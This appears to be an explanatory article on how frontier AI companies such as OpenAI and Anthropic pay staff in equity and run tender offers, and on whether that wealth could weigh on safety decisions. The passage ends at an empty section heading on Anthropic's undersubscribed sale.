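# Equity pay and tender offers at frontier AI companies, and their effect on safety decisions

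## How shares become part of an employee's pay

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their staff in both salary and equity, which is ownership of part of the company, or a right to acquire it or share in its value. Equity has made many of these employees rich, some while their company was still private. They could sell their shares then because the companies organised tender offers, in which buyers offer to purchase shares from many holders at one price within a set period.

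Critics argue that people whose wealth depends on a company's value will favour commercial success over safety measures that take money or time. How strong that pull could be depends partly on what an employee holds, when it becomes hers, and whether she can sell it. Both companies are American, so US tax and securities law shape most of these terms, as they do at any young technology company.

### Why companies pay in equity

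A young company usually spends more than it earns and pays salaries out of money raised from investors. Paying in shares uses none of that money. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) reviewed its rules on equity pay, it gave the usual reasons for offering it. Equity preserves cash, helps a company recruit and keep people, and can align employees' incentives with the success of the business. It also lets an employer offer more than it could afford in cash.

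Employers grant equity partly so that staff will care what the company is worth, and this is the reason that matters for the safety debate. Critics and defenders of the practice can agree on this purpose, but they disagree about what staff care less about as a result.

A company that sells securities must normally register them with the SEC first, which involves publishing detailed accounts. An exemption called Rule 701 lets private companies pay staff in securities without registering them. According to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024), any private company can issue up to $1 million of securities this way, and more if its assets or existing share count are large enough. A company that issues more than $10 million in twelve months must give the recipients financial statements and other disclosures.

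### Options, restricted stock units and vesting

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. This price is called the exercise price, or strike price, and using the option is called exercising it. The holder does not have to buy the share (SEC, 2024), so an option gains value when the share price rises above the exercise price and goes unused if it never does.

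Companies normally set the exercise price at the value of a share on the day of the grant, and tax law gives them a reason to. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Equity Stock Based Compensation Audit Techniques Guide*, a handbook for its examiners, warns that options priced below market value may fall under section 409A, a strict set of rules on deferred pay. As a result, two people with the same number of options can hold stakes of very different value if one joined when a share was worth $3 and the other when it was worth $30.

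A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share at no charge once stated conditions are met. The employee doesn't own the share until it is delivered. An RSU has some value at any share price above zero, whereas exercising an option brings an immediate gain only if the share price is above the exercise price.

Both kinds of grant usually vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages, mostly through months of service. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff. Nothing vests during the first twelve months, a quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly parts. Someone who quits after eighteen months therefore keeps three-eighths of the grant. Many companies also make new grants to existing staff, so that a person who has finished vesting one grant is partway through another and would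 lose the unvested part by leaving.

Private companies often attach a second condition to RSUs because an employee owes tax when the shares arrive and may have no market in which to sell some of them to pay it. *Restricted Stock Unit (RSU) Considerations* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, describes the typical solution, in which shares vest and arrive only once the employee can turn enough of them into cash to cover the tax. In practice, the employee must complete her months of service, and the company must also list on a stock exchange or be sold.

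An employee loses her grant if this second condition, a listing or sale, is not met before the grant expires. Goodwin's *What Are Double-Vest RSUs?* (2023), another law firm's guide, explains that tax is delayed only because there is a substantial risk of this loss. The company probably cannot extend the deadline. Lawyers have argued over how long the deadline may be, and Baker McKenzie's *Double-Trigger RSUs and the Question of the Seven-Year Term* discusses whether it may exceed seven years. The second part of Goodwin's guide (2023) adds that holders generally cannot sell these RSUs in a tender offer, because allowing them to do so could make tax due earlier even for colleagues who sold nothing.

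Baker McKenzie points out that an option holder can choose when to be taxed by choosing when to exercise. This helps explain why private companies kept using options long after public ones had moved to restricted stock units (RSUs).

### One grant, from signing to cash

Suppose an engineer joins a private company and receives 10,000 options at an exercise price of $3, on the four-year schedule with a one-year cliff. She owes no tax at the grant. She stays the full four years, and a share is then worth $30. Her options are worth $270,000 on paper, which is 10,000 times the $27 difference between the two prices.

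To turn the options into shares, she must first pay the company $30,000. Her tax depends on which of two legal kinds of option she holds. With the simpler kind, "nonstatutory" options, the $270,000 difference between the shares' value and what she pays for them counts as income in the year she exercises, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 427, Stock options*. If federal, state and payroll taxes together take 40%, a rate assumed here for round numbers, she owes $108,000. She therefore needs $138,000 in cash to get shares she may be unable to sell. If she can sell them at once for $30 each, she collects $300,000 and keeps $162,000 after paying for the shares and the tax.

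Incentive stock options, the other kind, can leave her with more after tax. According to the IRS's *Publication 525 (2025), Taxable and Nontaxable Income*, she owes no regular income tax when she exercises. If she then keeps the shares for at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant, her whole profit is a capital gain, which US law usually taxes at a lower rate than wages. But the $270,000 still counts toward the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that can produce a large bill in the year of exercise even if she has sold no shares. If she leaves the company, she has to exercise within three months to keep this tax treatment.

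The favourable rules also apply only to options on the first $100,000 of stock, valued at the grant date, that become exercisable in any one year. The engineer's entire grant covered $30,000 of stock, so all of it qualifies. If the shares had already cost $300 at the grant date, the same 10,000 options would cover $750,000 of stock in each year of vesting, and most of them would not qualify. Employees who join a company when it is already valuable therefore get little from these rules.

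If the share price then falls to $2, the engineer's unexercised options have no immediate value, because she would have to pay $3 for a $2 share. She has lost a hoped-for gain but no cash. If she instead held nonstatutory options, exercised them when the shares were worth $30 and kept the shares, she has spent $138,000, including tax, on stock now worth $20,000. Her tax bill was based on the price at exercise and does not shrink when the price falls. Selling would give her a capital loss, but she could use it mainly against capital gains, which she may not have.

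If she had 10,000 RSUs instead of the options, and the second condition were also met, she would pay nothing for the shares and owe tax on their full value when she received them. The table compares the two grants, assuming that the options are nonstatutory, the same 40% tax rate applies, and she sells the shares on the day she receives them.

| | 10,000 options at $3 | 10,000 RSUs |
|---|---|---|
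| Price to acquire the shares | $30,000 | $0 |
| Taxable pay if a share is worth $30 | $270,000 | $300,000 |
| Tax at the assumed 40% | $108,000 | $120,000 |
| Cash left after selling at $30 | $162,000 | $180,000 |
| Cash left if a share is worth $2 | $0, options unused | $12,000 |

A company would offer fewer RSUs than options, since each RSU is worth more when it is granted. Even so, an option holder whose exercise price is close to the current share price has much to gain from a rise and little more to lose from a fall, while the value of each RSU rises and falls dollar for dollar with the share price.

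Congress has eased the tax problem a little. According to the IRS, some private-company employees can choose to postpone income tax on shares from options or RSUs for up to five years after vesting. The company must have a written plan that covers at least 80% of its US employees, and chief executives, finance chiefs and the highest-paid officers are not eligible. The postponement ends early if the shares list on an exchange or become transferable.

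### Where the share price comes from

A private company's shares have no daily quoted price. The valuation reported in newspapers usually comes from a funding round, in which investors buy newly created shares. It is the price they pay per share multiplied by the company's number of shares. The result depends on when the shares are counted and what the count includes.

Suppose the engineer's company has 10 million shares, including her 10,000. At $30 a share, the company is worth $300 million and she owns 0.1% of it. The company then raises $75 million by selling 2.5 million new shares at $30. Its valuation goes from $300 million before the new cash arrives (pre-money) to $375 million afterward (post-money). Her stake falls to 0.08%, which is called dilution, but it is still worth $300,000. Existing holders lose money from dilution when the company issues new shares for less than they are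 worth.

An investor's stake depends on whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. In an example from the SEC's glossary, an investor offers $250,000 at a "$1 million valuation". That buys 20% of the company if the $1 million is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money. The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. If the engineer's company also had 2 million unexercised options and undelivered RSUs before the round, including them would raise its pre-money valuation from $300 million to $360 million without any change in the business.

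The valuation reported in newspapers also tends to overstate what employees' shares are worth. Investors in funding rounds mostly buy preferred shares, while employees get common shares through their grants. Preferred shares usually cost more because they carry extra rights, above all a liquidation preference, which is the right to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up.

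Suppose that the investors who put in $75 million have the right to take that sum back first, that all other shares are common, and that the company later sells for $90 million. The investors take their $75 million, and the owners of the other 10 million shares divide the remaining $15 million. They get $1.50 a share, compared with $7.20 if the money were split equally among all shares. The engineer's shares, worth $300,000 at the funding-round price, bring in $15,000, half of what she paid to exercise her options. At a successful company this preference rarely matters, because preferred shares usually convert into common shares when the company lists.

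### Rich on paper

An earlier recruit at the same company might hold 200,000 shares, worth $6 million at $30 each, and still struggle to put down a deposit on a house. Shares that private companies issue to staff under Rule 701 are "restricted securities", which the holder cannot freely resell to the public. For companies that do not publish regular reports, the SEC (2007) kept a one-year holding period before any public resale. The company's own rules add to these legal limits, as the financial adviser Ayco notes in *Private Company Equity Compensation*, and may require the company's consent to a sale or give it the first chance to buy.

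That leaves three main ways for an employee to turn her holding into cash:

- **A tender offer.** The company arranges for investors to buy from many employees at once, or buys the shares itself, and decides who may sell and how much.
- **A private sale.** The employee finds a buyer herself. She needs a legal exemption that fits the sale, and SEC staff list several, each with its own conditions. At many companies she also needs her employer's permission.
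- **A public listing.** The shares begin to trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them, though staff may have to wait out a "lock-up" period before selling.

Employees can also get cash if another company acquires their employer, but a rank-and-file employee has little say over whether that happens. Before a listing, an employee therefore usually needs her employer's cooperation to sell at all. A listing reduces that dependence. Ninety days after a company starts reporting to the SEC, its ordinary employees can resell their Rule 701 shares without the one-year wait, unless a lock-up or company rule prevents it.

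## What OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals grant

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for researchers with Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All five pay partly in equity. But the value of an Anthropic employee's equity depends on how one AI lab does, while a Google DeepMind researcher owns stock in a company that makes most of its money from advertising. The Google researcher can also sell shares as soon as they vest, whereas staff at a private lab have to wait for a tender offer or a listing.

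### OpenAI's profit participation units

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It came to grant staff profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary shares or options. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes PPUs as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Outside investors who put money into the subsidiary were similarly entitled to a share of its profits without owning stock in OpenAI, according to Sherwood News.

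For someone who joined around 2023, a grant worked like this:

1. OpenAI granted her units with a stated value, say $2 million. She paid nothing for them, and she would never have to pay an exercise price.
2. The units vested as she stayed with the company.
3. If the subsidiary distributed profits, she would receive a share of them up to a ceiling of ten times the original value, or $20 million in this case. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess.
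4. Until there were profits to distribute, she could get cash only by selling her units. She had to wait two years before selling any, and OpenAI decided when to hold a sale and who could take part.

Because OpenAI was losing money, people got rich through the fourth step, selling their units. The Information reported that in one early sale, completed in 2023, investors bought units at a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion. OpenAI then had about 400 employees. The sellers received cash at once from buyers who were betting on profits that might arrive many years later.

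Returns on PPUs were capped, unlike returns on ordinary shares. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites the company's statement that it capped returns for employees as well as investors. An early employee whose units had already risen tenfold had reached the cap, so she had nothing more to gain from growth and would do best financially by selling at the next opportunity, while a colleague who had just joined could still make ten times her grant. The cap therefore weakened the financial incentive to pursue growth most for the longest-serving employees.

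OpenAI removed the ceiling on employees' gains in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. Staff became shareholders, with a claim on any increase in the company's value. OpenAI has also moved to RSUs for newer grants. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for the company's staff, says that gains on PPUs typically count as capital gains when the holder sells. RSUs may instead count as ordinary income when a sale or listing makes them liquid, which usually leaves the employee with less after tax, and she often has to sell some shares at once to cover the bill.

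### How much OpenAI pays in stock

OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, which implies a total of about $6 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported the average from financial data that OpenAI showed investors. Stock pay equals 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, compared with 32.6% at the software company Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Meta before they went public. The average for 18 technology companies was about 6%.

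The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, because a few very large grants to researchers can pull it far above what most people get. OpenAI's ratio also relies on a 2025 projection of pay and revenue, while the other companies' ratios come from securities filings, according to a note in the Journal's article, which the blogger Low (2026) reposted. The projection implies revenue of about $13 billion.

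An accounting rule makes the gap between OpenAI and some of these companies look larger than it was. If RSUs vest only once a company goes public, the company generally records no expense for them until then. Meta, then called Facebook, had granted many such RSUs and recorded roughly $1 billion of delayed expense when it went public in 2012. That was more than a quarter of its revenue in 2011, the year the 5.9% figure covers. OpenAI's PPUs did not need a listing to vest. Even so, *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from the employee-ownership institute NCEO, puts OpenAI's stock pay per employee at about 4.5 times what Google disclosed for 2003, after adjusting for inflation.

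According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, OpenAI forecast in investor documents that its equity pay would rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030. Starting from $6 billion in 2025, it would reach about $21 billion in 2030.

### Anthropic's options and RSUs

Anthropic has used more conventional grants. At its November 2026 listing, current and former staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares, and RSUs covered another 1.03 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, which cites the final prospectus.

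*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) treats the value of that pool as employees' combined wealth, which works out to about $44 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. This overstates what they owned. EconoTimes notes that none of the RSUs in the count had met their service condition, so about $85 billion of the total was for work that staff had yet to complete. The calculation also ignores the cost of exercising the options and divides former employees' options among current staff.

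The value of an employee's equity depends more on when she joined than on her job. 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on the listing, puts the average exercise price of Anthropic's options at $2.91, but at only $0.52 for those that staff had received by the end of 2023 and not yet exercised. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 a share. They covered about $18 million of stock at the time, and at the listing price of $83 they were worth more than $1.1 billion after the exercise cost and before tax. The same report describes a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job managing executives' calendars and expenses, which offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as an important part of total pay.

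An early Anthropic option with a $0.52 exercise price behaves almost exactly like a share. If the share price halved from $83 to $41.50, the gain on that option would fall from $82.48 to $40.98, also about half. The gain on an option with a $70 exercise price would fall from $13 to nothing. Anthropic's early staff therefore have far more to lose from a fall in the share price than recent option holders do.

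*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes the restricted stock units (RSUs) that Anthropic granted in 2026 to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Each received 2.4 million RSUs in February and another 537,000 in July. The RSUs begin to pay out only once the company has listed, in quarterly instalments over several years, and only while the recipient still works there. Such a grant gives its holder a direct financial interest in the listing going ahead and, afterward, in the share price on each vesting date.

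In its filing, Anthropic valued the stock and options the Amodeis received in 2025 at about $13 million combined. Gerut calculates that the same awards would be worth about $330 million if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion. Companies measure the cost of a grant mainly by its value on the day they make it, so an employee's gain from a later rise in the share price doesn't appear as pay.

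For the same reason, Anthropic's reported staff costs are a poor guide to what its staff have gained. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports from an updated prospectus that the company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. That is $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. The quarter's compensation was only about a tenth of revenue, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $16.8 billion. This does not show that Anthropic pays less stock than OpenAI did in 2025, because Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast and, under the usual accounting rule, the cost of RSUs that required a listing would not appear until the fourth quarter.

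Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the cofounders also receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which gives them a vote on certain limited matters but no claim on the company's money. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company. Many of the employees have a fortune that depends on the share price.

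### Stock in a larger company

xAI's staff held claims on an AI company until February 2026, when SpaceX absorbed it. According to press reports of the merger terms, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, at prices that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Someone with 10,000 xAI shares therefore ended up with 1,433 SpaceX shares of the same total value, about $755,000.

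The merger left the paper value of her holding unchanged but made it depend much less on xAI, which was only a fifth of the combined company. A $100 billion rise in xAI's value would have increased her holding by 40% before the merger but by only 8% afterward, when most of her wealth depended on rockets and satellites. She also came much closer to being able to sell, because SpaceX listed in June 2026, at a valuation that Fore gives as $1.77 trillion. Musk's own awards are also tied to more than AI. Gerut reports that before the listing SpaceX gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares, tied to market-value milestones and to projects that include a human colony on Mars and data centres in space.

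Researchers at Google DeepMind receive RSUs in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's researchers receive RSUs in Meta. Both stocks trade publicly, so these grants need no listing condition. Vested shares are close to cash because employees can sell them at the market price, subject to the company's trading rules. A DeepMind researcher who thinks Alphabet is taking too much risk can sell her vested shares and put the money into something else.

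Her influence over the share price is also much smaller. When a lab succeeds, the gain on a holding depends on the value the lab adds divided by the value of the whole company. The table shows this for an employee with $1 million of stock whose lab adds $100 billion to the company's value. It uses the $830 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported for OpenAI and the listing valuations of Anthropic and SpaceX. The last row is a hypothetical company on the scale of the largest technology companies.

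| Company whose stock she holds | Value of the company | Gain on $1 million of stock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $830 billion | $120,000 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $67,000 |
| SpaceX, for a member of xAI's staff | $1.77 trillion | $56,000 |
| A large listed parent | $4 trillion | $25,000 |

An OpenAI employee would gain almost five times as much as an employee of the large parent company. If equity makes people favour commercial success, the effect should be stronger at a company that only does AI, at least for holdings of equal size. But a large enough grant can cancel the difference, and some of Meta's grants have been very large.

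The table covers only gains from the lab's own success, but harm from the lab can spread to the rest of the company. If a Google model caused a disaster, lawsuits and new regulation could damage Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses as well as its AI lab, and every employee with Alphabet stock would share the loss. Employees with stock in a conglomerate may therefore have relatively more reason to be careful, because they receive a small part of the lab's gains while its accidents could also reduce the value of the rest of their holding. But a conglomerate that fears losing its main business to a rival's AI may push its lab to move quickly, and employees with stock would benefit if that worked.

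### The contest for researchers

In 2025, Meta set off the most expensive round of recruiting by building a new AI group largely with people from other labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted a package of about $250 million over four years.

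Headline figures like these usually add up several years of pay, much of it in stock that has yet to vest. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Under ordinary vesting terms, someone who leaves that early gives up most of the total.

A listed company has to offer large sums partly because its stock is unlikely to multiply in value. A recruit at a young lab can accept a smaller grant in the hope that it will grow tenfold or more, as many early grants at OpenAI and Anthropic did. Meta was already worth more than $1 trillion and could not plausibly offer such growth, but it could offer stock that recruits could sell as it vested.

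The most successful labs are now losing that advantage. Rao's options gained value as the share price rose 64-fold, from $1.30 to $83. For someone who joined Anthropic at its listing price to see the same increase, the company would have to be worth about $96 trillion, roughly three times annual US economic output. Anthropic can still offer new staff a great deal of money, but only by granting more stock at the outset.

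OpenAI responded to the recruiting pressure by paying more and letting staff own their equity sooner. It gave one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers in August 2025, according to Particle.news. OpenAI also cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished the cliff that December. xAI had made a similar change a few months earlier. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025), Walker, who writes for the equity-software company Carta, describes the move as a way to win scarce engineers from rival labs. He doubts it will change how startups in general grant equity.

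A vesting cliff puts the risk of a bad match on the employee, who gets nothing if she leaves or loses her job before it ends. A recruit with several offers can refuse that risk. Suppose she is granted $6 million of stock over four years, based on OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, and leaves after five months. She keeps $625,000 if the stock vests monthly from the start, but would have kept nothing under either of the old cliffs.

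Removing the vesting cliff reduces what an employee loses if she quits over safety in her first months. It makes little difference later. After a year, she has $4.5 million of unvested stock with or without a cliff, and if the share price triples, she would forfeit $13.5 million by leaving. Competition has removed the cliff but increased the amount that longer-serving employees give up when they leave.

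Anthropic has tried to screen for people whom this money would not sway. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers who put money ahead of the mission. The question may put off some applicants, but the answers are weak evidence about the rest, because candidates can easily guess what the company wants to hear and they answer before they have any stock to lose.

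Competition can also reduce what employees lose by leaving, though mainly if they stay in the industry. Employers often grant new hires stock to replace what they forfeit. A rival AI lab can afford to do this for a researcher with millions of dollars in unvested stock, but a university, government agency or safety nonprofit usually cannot. An employee who distrusts one lab may therefore lose little money by moving to a competitor, while one who wants to stop building frontier AI altogether has to give up the unvested stock.

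## How tender offers work and what they have paid

An employee who leaves a private lab keeps her vested stock but cannot spend it until someone buys it. Before Anthropic's listing, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic sold their shares mainly through tender offers. Most of these were secondary sales, in which an outside buyer pays the shareholder, not the company, for existing shares.

Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies received about $14 billion from private share sales in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI's staff received more than $9 billion of this, in at least eight sales. Wilson also cites Carta's figure of about $1.7 billion for all sales by staff at private companies in 2025. OpenAI's staff sold almost four times as much in a single offer that October, so Carta's figure evidently leaves out some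 of the biggest deals.

### From board approval to payment

A tender offer normally starts when the company's board waives any restrictions on transferring staff shares and approves the buyer and the main terms. If the company is buying the shares itself, the board must also approve the spending.

In an unusually well-documented sale in late 2024, the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from current and former staff. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported the offer's rules while it was still open.

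SoftBank paid $210 a share, in line with OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in a funding round that October. Companies often take the price from a recent round because investors have just negotiated it. Employees have no say in the price and decide only whether to sell and how much. The price is often good for them, since the investors in the round usually paid it for preferred shares. But a high price makes equity less attractive to later recruits, because the appraisal that sets the exercise price of new options has to take recent share sales into account.

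About 400 current and former OpenAI employees were eligible to sell to SoftBank, and all of them had received their equity more than two years earlier. OpenAI then had more than 2,000 employees, so fewer than one in five current employees could take part. The company had recently loosened rules that had put former staff at a disadvantage in earlier sales.

Each seller could sell up to $10 million of vested stock, or about 47,600 shares. A cap like this spreads the buyer's money among more people. It also leaves the largest holders with most of their stake, which suits a buyer who wants senior staff to keep caring about the company's value.

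Sellers then receive an offer document that explains the terms, the tax treatment and the risks. A private company can disclose much less than a listed company must, although US law forbids false or misleading statements in any tender offer. The company usually knows more than the sellers. Its managers may be negotiating a funding round at a higher price, or know how well an unreleased model performs, while an engineer elsewhere in the company may be unaware of both.

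In the US, the SEC's Rule 14e-1 also gives holders time to think by generally requiring a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. If the buyer changes the price, the offer must stay open for at least ten business days after the announcement. The buyer must pay promptly once the offer ends. No statute defines a tender offer, and courts look at features such as whether the buyer approaches many holders at once, on fixed terms and with a deadline. Sales organised for hundreds of employees have most of these features, so companies generally follow the rules.

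The SEC also requires a tender offer for a listed company's shares to be open to every holder of that class of share. If holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, the buyer must take the same proportion of what each one offered. Neither rule applies to private companies, so OpenAI could exclude recent hires and choose whose shares the buyer would take first.

OpenAI used this freedom in the SoftBank sale. Eligible holders could sell about $2 billion of stock, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If holders offered more than SoftBank would buy, current employees would still sell everything they had offered, up to the $10 million cap, and only former employees would have their sales cut. OpenAI guaranteed that each former employee could sell at least $2 million.

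Suppose current staff had offered $1.2 billion in shares and former staff $800 million. If OpenAI had treated both groups equally, everyone could have sold 80% of what they offered. Under its actual rules, current staff would have sold everything they offered, and former staff would have shared the remaining $400 million, selling half of what they offered on average.

The sale came to about $1.5 billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). That is slightly below SoftBank's limit, so OpenAI probably turned away few sellers or none. When holders offer fewer shares than the buyer wants, the buyer usually buys all of them, unless the offer sets a minimum.

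At settlement, the sellers hand over their shares and receive the money. Option holders can often exercise and sell on the same day. If the engineer with 10,000 options sold half her holding at $30 a share, the company would deduct the exercise price and the tax from the proceeds. She would receive $81,000 without putting up any of her own money, and keep 5,000 options.

### Outside buyers and company money

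In most of OpenAI's sales, outside investors such as SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought the shares. In August 2026, OpenAI instead bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff itself, at a valuation of $852 billion. It paid from its own balance sheet, according to 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI could afford the purchase, which equalled about 6% of the $122 billion it had raised from investors in March.

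The seller gets the same cash either way, but the source of the money matters to the other shareholders. After its funding round, the engineer's company has 12.5 million shares at $30 each, for a valuation of $375 million. If an outside investor buys 500,000 shares from staff for $15 million, the company's cash and share count stay the same, and only the ownership of those shares changes.

If the company buys those shares itself and cancels them, it spends $15 million in cash and has 12 million shares left. Its valuation falls to $360 million, but each share is still worth $30. Someone who kept 10,000 shares now owns 0.083% of the company instead of 0.08%.

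That calculation assumes the shares were worth $30. If they were worth only $20, an outside buyer would have overpaid by $5 million and would bear the loss alone. If the company overpays, the loss falls on its remaining shareholders, including employees who did not sell. A company purchase is also weaker evidence of what the shares are worth, because no outsider has risked money at that price.

OpenAI could have spent the $7 billion on computing power or safety research instead. It could not have done so with the $1.5 billion from 2024, which SoftBank paid. However, OpenAI might have had to pay staff more to keep them if they could not sell their shares.

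The purchase came after OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June. 赵 describes the purchase as a clear sign that the company was preparing to go public. But Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology stocks had become volatile. Letting staff sell shares is consistent with either plan, because it is a common step before a listing and also makes a longer wait easier for employees to accept.

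### The October 2025 sale

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a share sale more than four times the size of the SoftBank deal. Current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation to Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer Investment Group, Abu Dhabi's MGX and T. Rowe Price (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*). OpenAI's revenue for the first half of that year was about $4.3 billion (RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*).

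By August, talks were under way about a $6 billion sale of OpenAI stock that would be open to people who had spent at least two years at the company (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). OpenAI's investors could not sell, although early investors sometimes take part in such deals.

OpenAI put the offer to staff in early September and raised the amount they could sell to $10.3 billion. Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* reports that staff had until the end of the month to decide, which is consistent with the minimum offer period of 20 business days. Under the final terms, sellers reportedly had to have held their shares for two years. For an employee with several grants, this is stricter than requiring two years of service, because her latest shares may be too new to sell even if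 she has worked there long enough.

More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires who each cashed out*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly how the money was divided:

| Group | Number of sellers | Total | Average per person |
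|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers at the $30 million limit | 75 | $2.25 billion | $30 million |
| Everyone else | 525 | $4.35 billion | $8.3 million |
| All sellers | 600 | $6.6 billion | $11 million |

The true average for the second group is a little below $8.3 million, because somewhat more than 600 people sold. Some of them may have sold much less than that. All these amounts are before tax.

OpenAI raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million per person at the investors' request. Under the old limit, 600 people could have sold at most $6 billion, and only if each had $10 million to sell. The 75 largest sellers alone would have received $1.5 billion less. Investor demand therefore partly determined how much these employees could reduce their dependence on OpenAI's share price.

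Most of OpenAI's staff did not sell any shares. The company had roughly 4,000 employees when it reported its average stock pay, and many had joined too recently to be eligible to sell.

### What the companies' staff have sold

The table lists the sales for which press reports give a valuation. It leaves out several of OpenAI's smaller or less documented sales.

| Company | Date | Buyer | Valuation | Amount sold |
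|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Investors | About $27 billion | Not reported |
| OpenAI | February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | Not reported |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion ($210 a share) | About $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Mid-2025 | SoftBank | $300 billion | $1 billion |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
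| OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | About $7 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Anthropic | About $58 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Outside investors | $350 billion | Less than the $5 billion to $6 billion on offer |

These sales can take a long time to arrange. OpenAI began arranging the 2023 sale in autumn 2022, during talks with Microsoft about a multibillion-dollar investment, according to The Information. It had planned the next sale for 2023 as well, but the process was interrupted when the board dismissed Altman that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in February that the sale was complete.

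The mid-2025 sale shows how much timing can cost a seller. SoftBank bought $1 billion of staff shares at a $300 billion valuation, in a deal it began negotiating before talks about the $500 billion sale started. Clark reported both deals in the same article that August. If the number of shares had stayed the same, the stock SoftBank bought would have fetched about $1.67 billion a few months later.

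### Why a rising valuation overstates the gain on a share

OpenAI's valuation rose 70%, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. The shares employees already held rose by a smaller percentage, because the $852 billion is a post-money figure, which includes the $122 billion that investors had just paid for new shares.

The pre-money valuation was $730 billion, so the share price rose by about 46% if both valuations counted shares in the same way and OpenAI issued no new shares in between. Any new shares would make the gain smaller. In August 2025, OpenAI was still collecting money for a $40 billion round priced at $300 billion and was also granting stock to staff.

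Under these assumptions, stock that an employee could have sold for $1 million in October was worth at most about $1.46 million in March, compared with $1.7 million based on the headline valuations.

The same distinction explains why two reports about the 2026 buyback seem to conflict. Wilson reported in June that OpenAI was planning a sale at $730 billion, and reports of the completed deal in August put it at $852 billion. Both figures correspond to the share price investors paid in March. The first excludes the new money they invested and the second includes it, so the higher figure does not mean that sellers received a better price.

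AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, including the new money. Without the new money, the valuation was $58 billion, the figure that Wilson links to Anthropic's first buyback that May. If the buyback used that round's share price, employees sold at the price investors had paid two months earlier.

### Anthropic's undersubscribed sale

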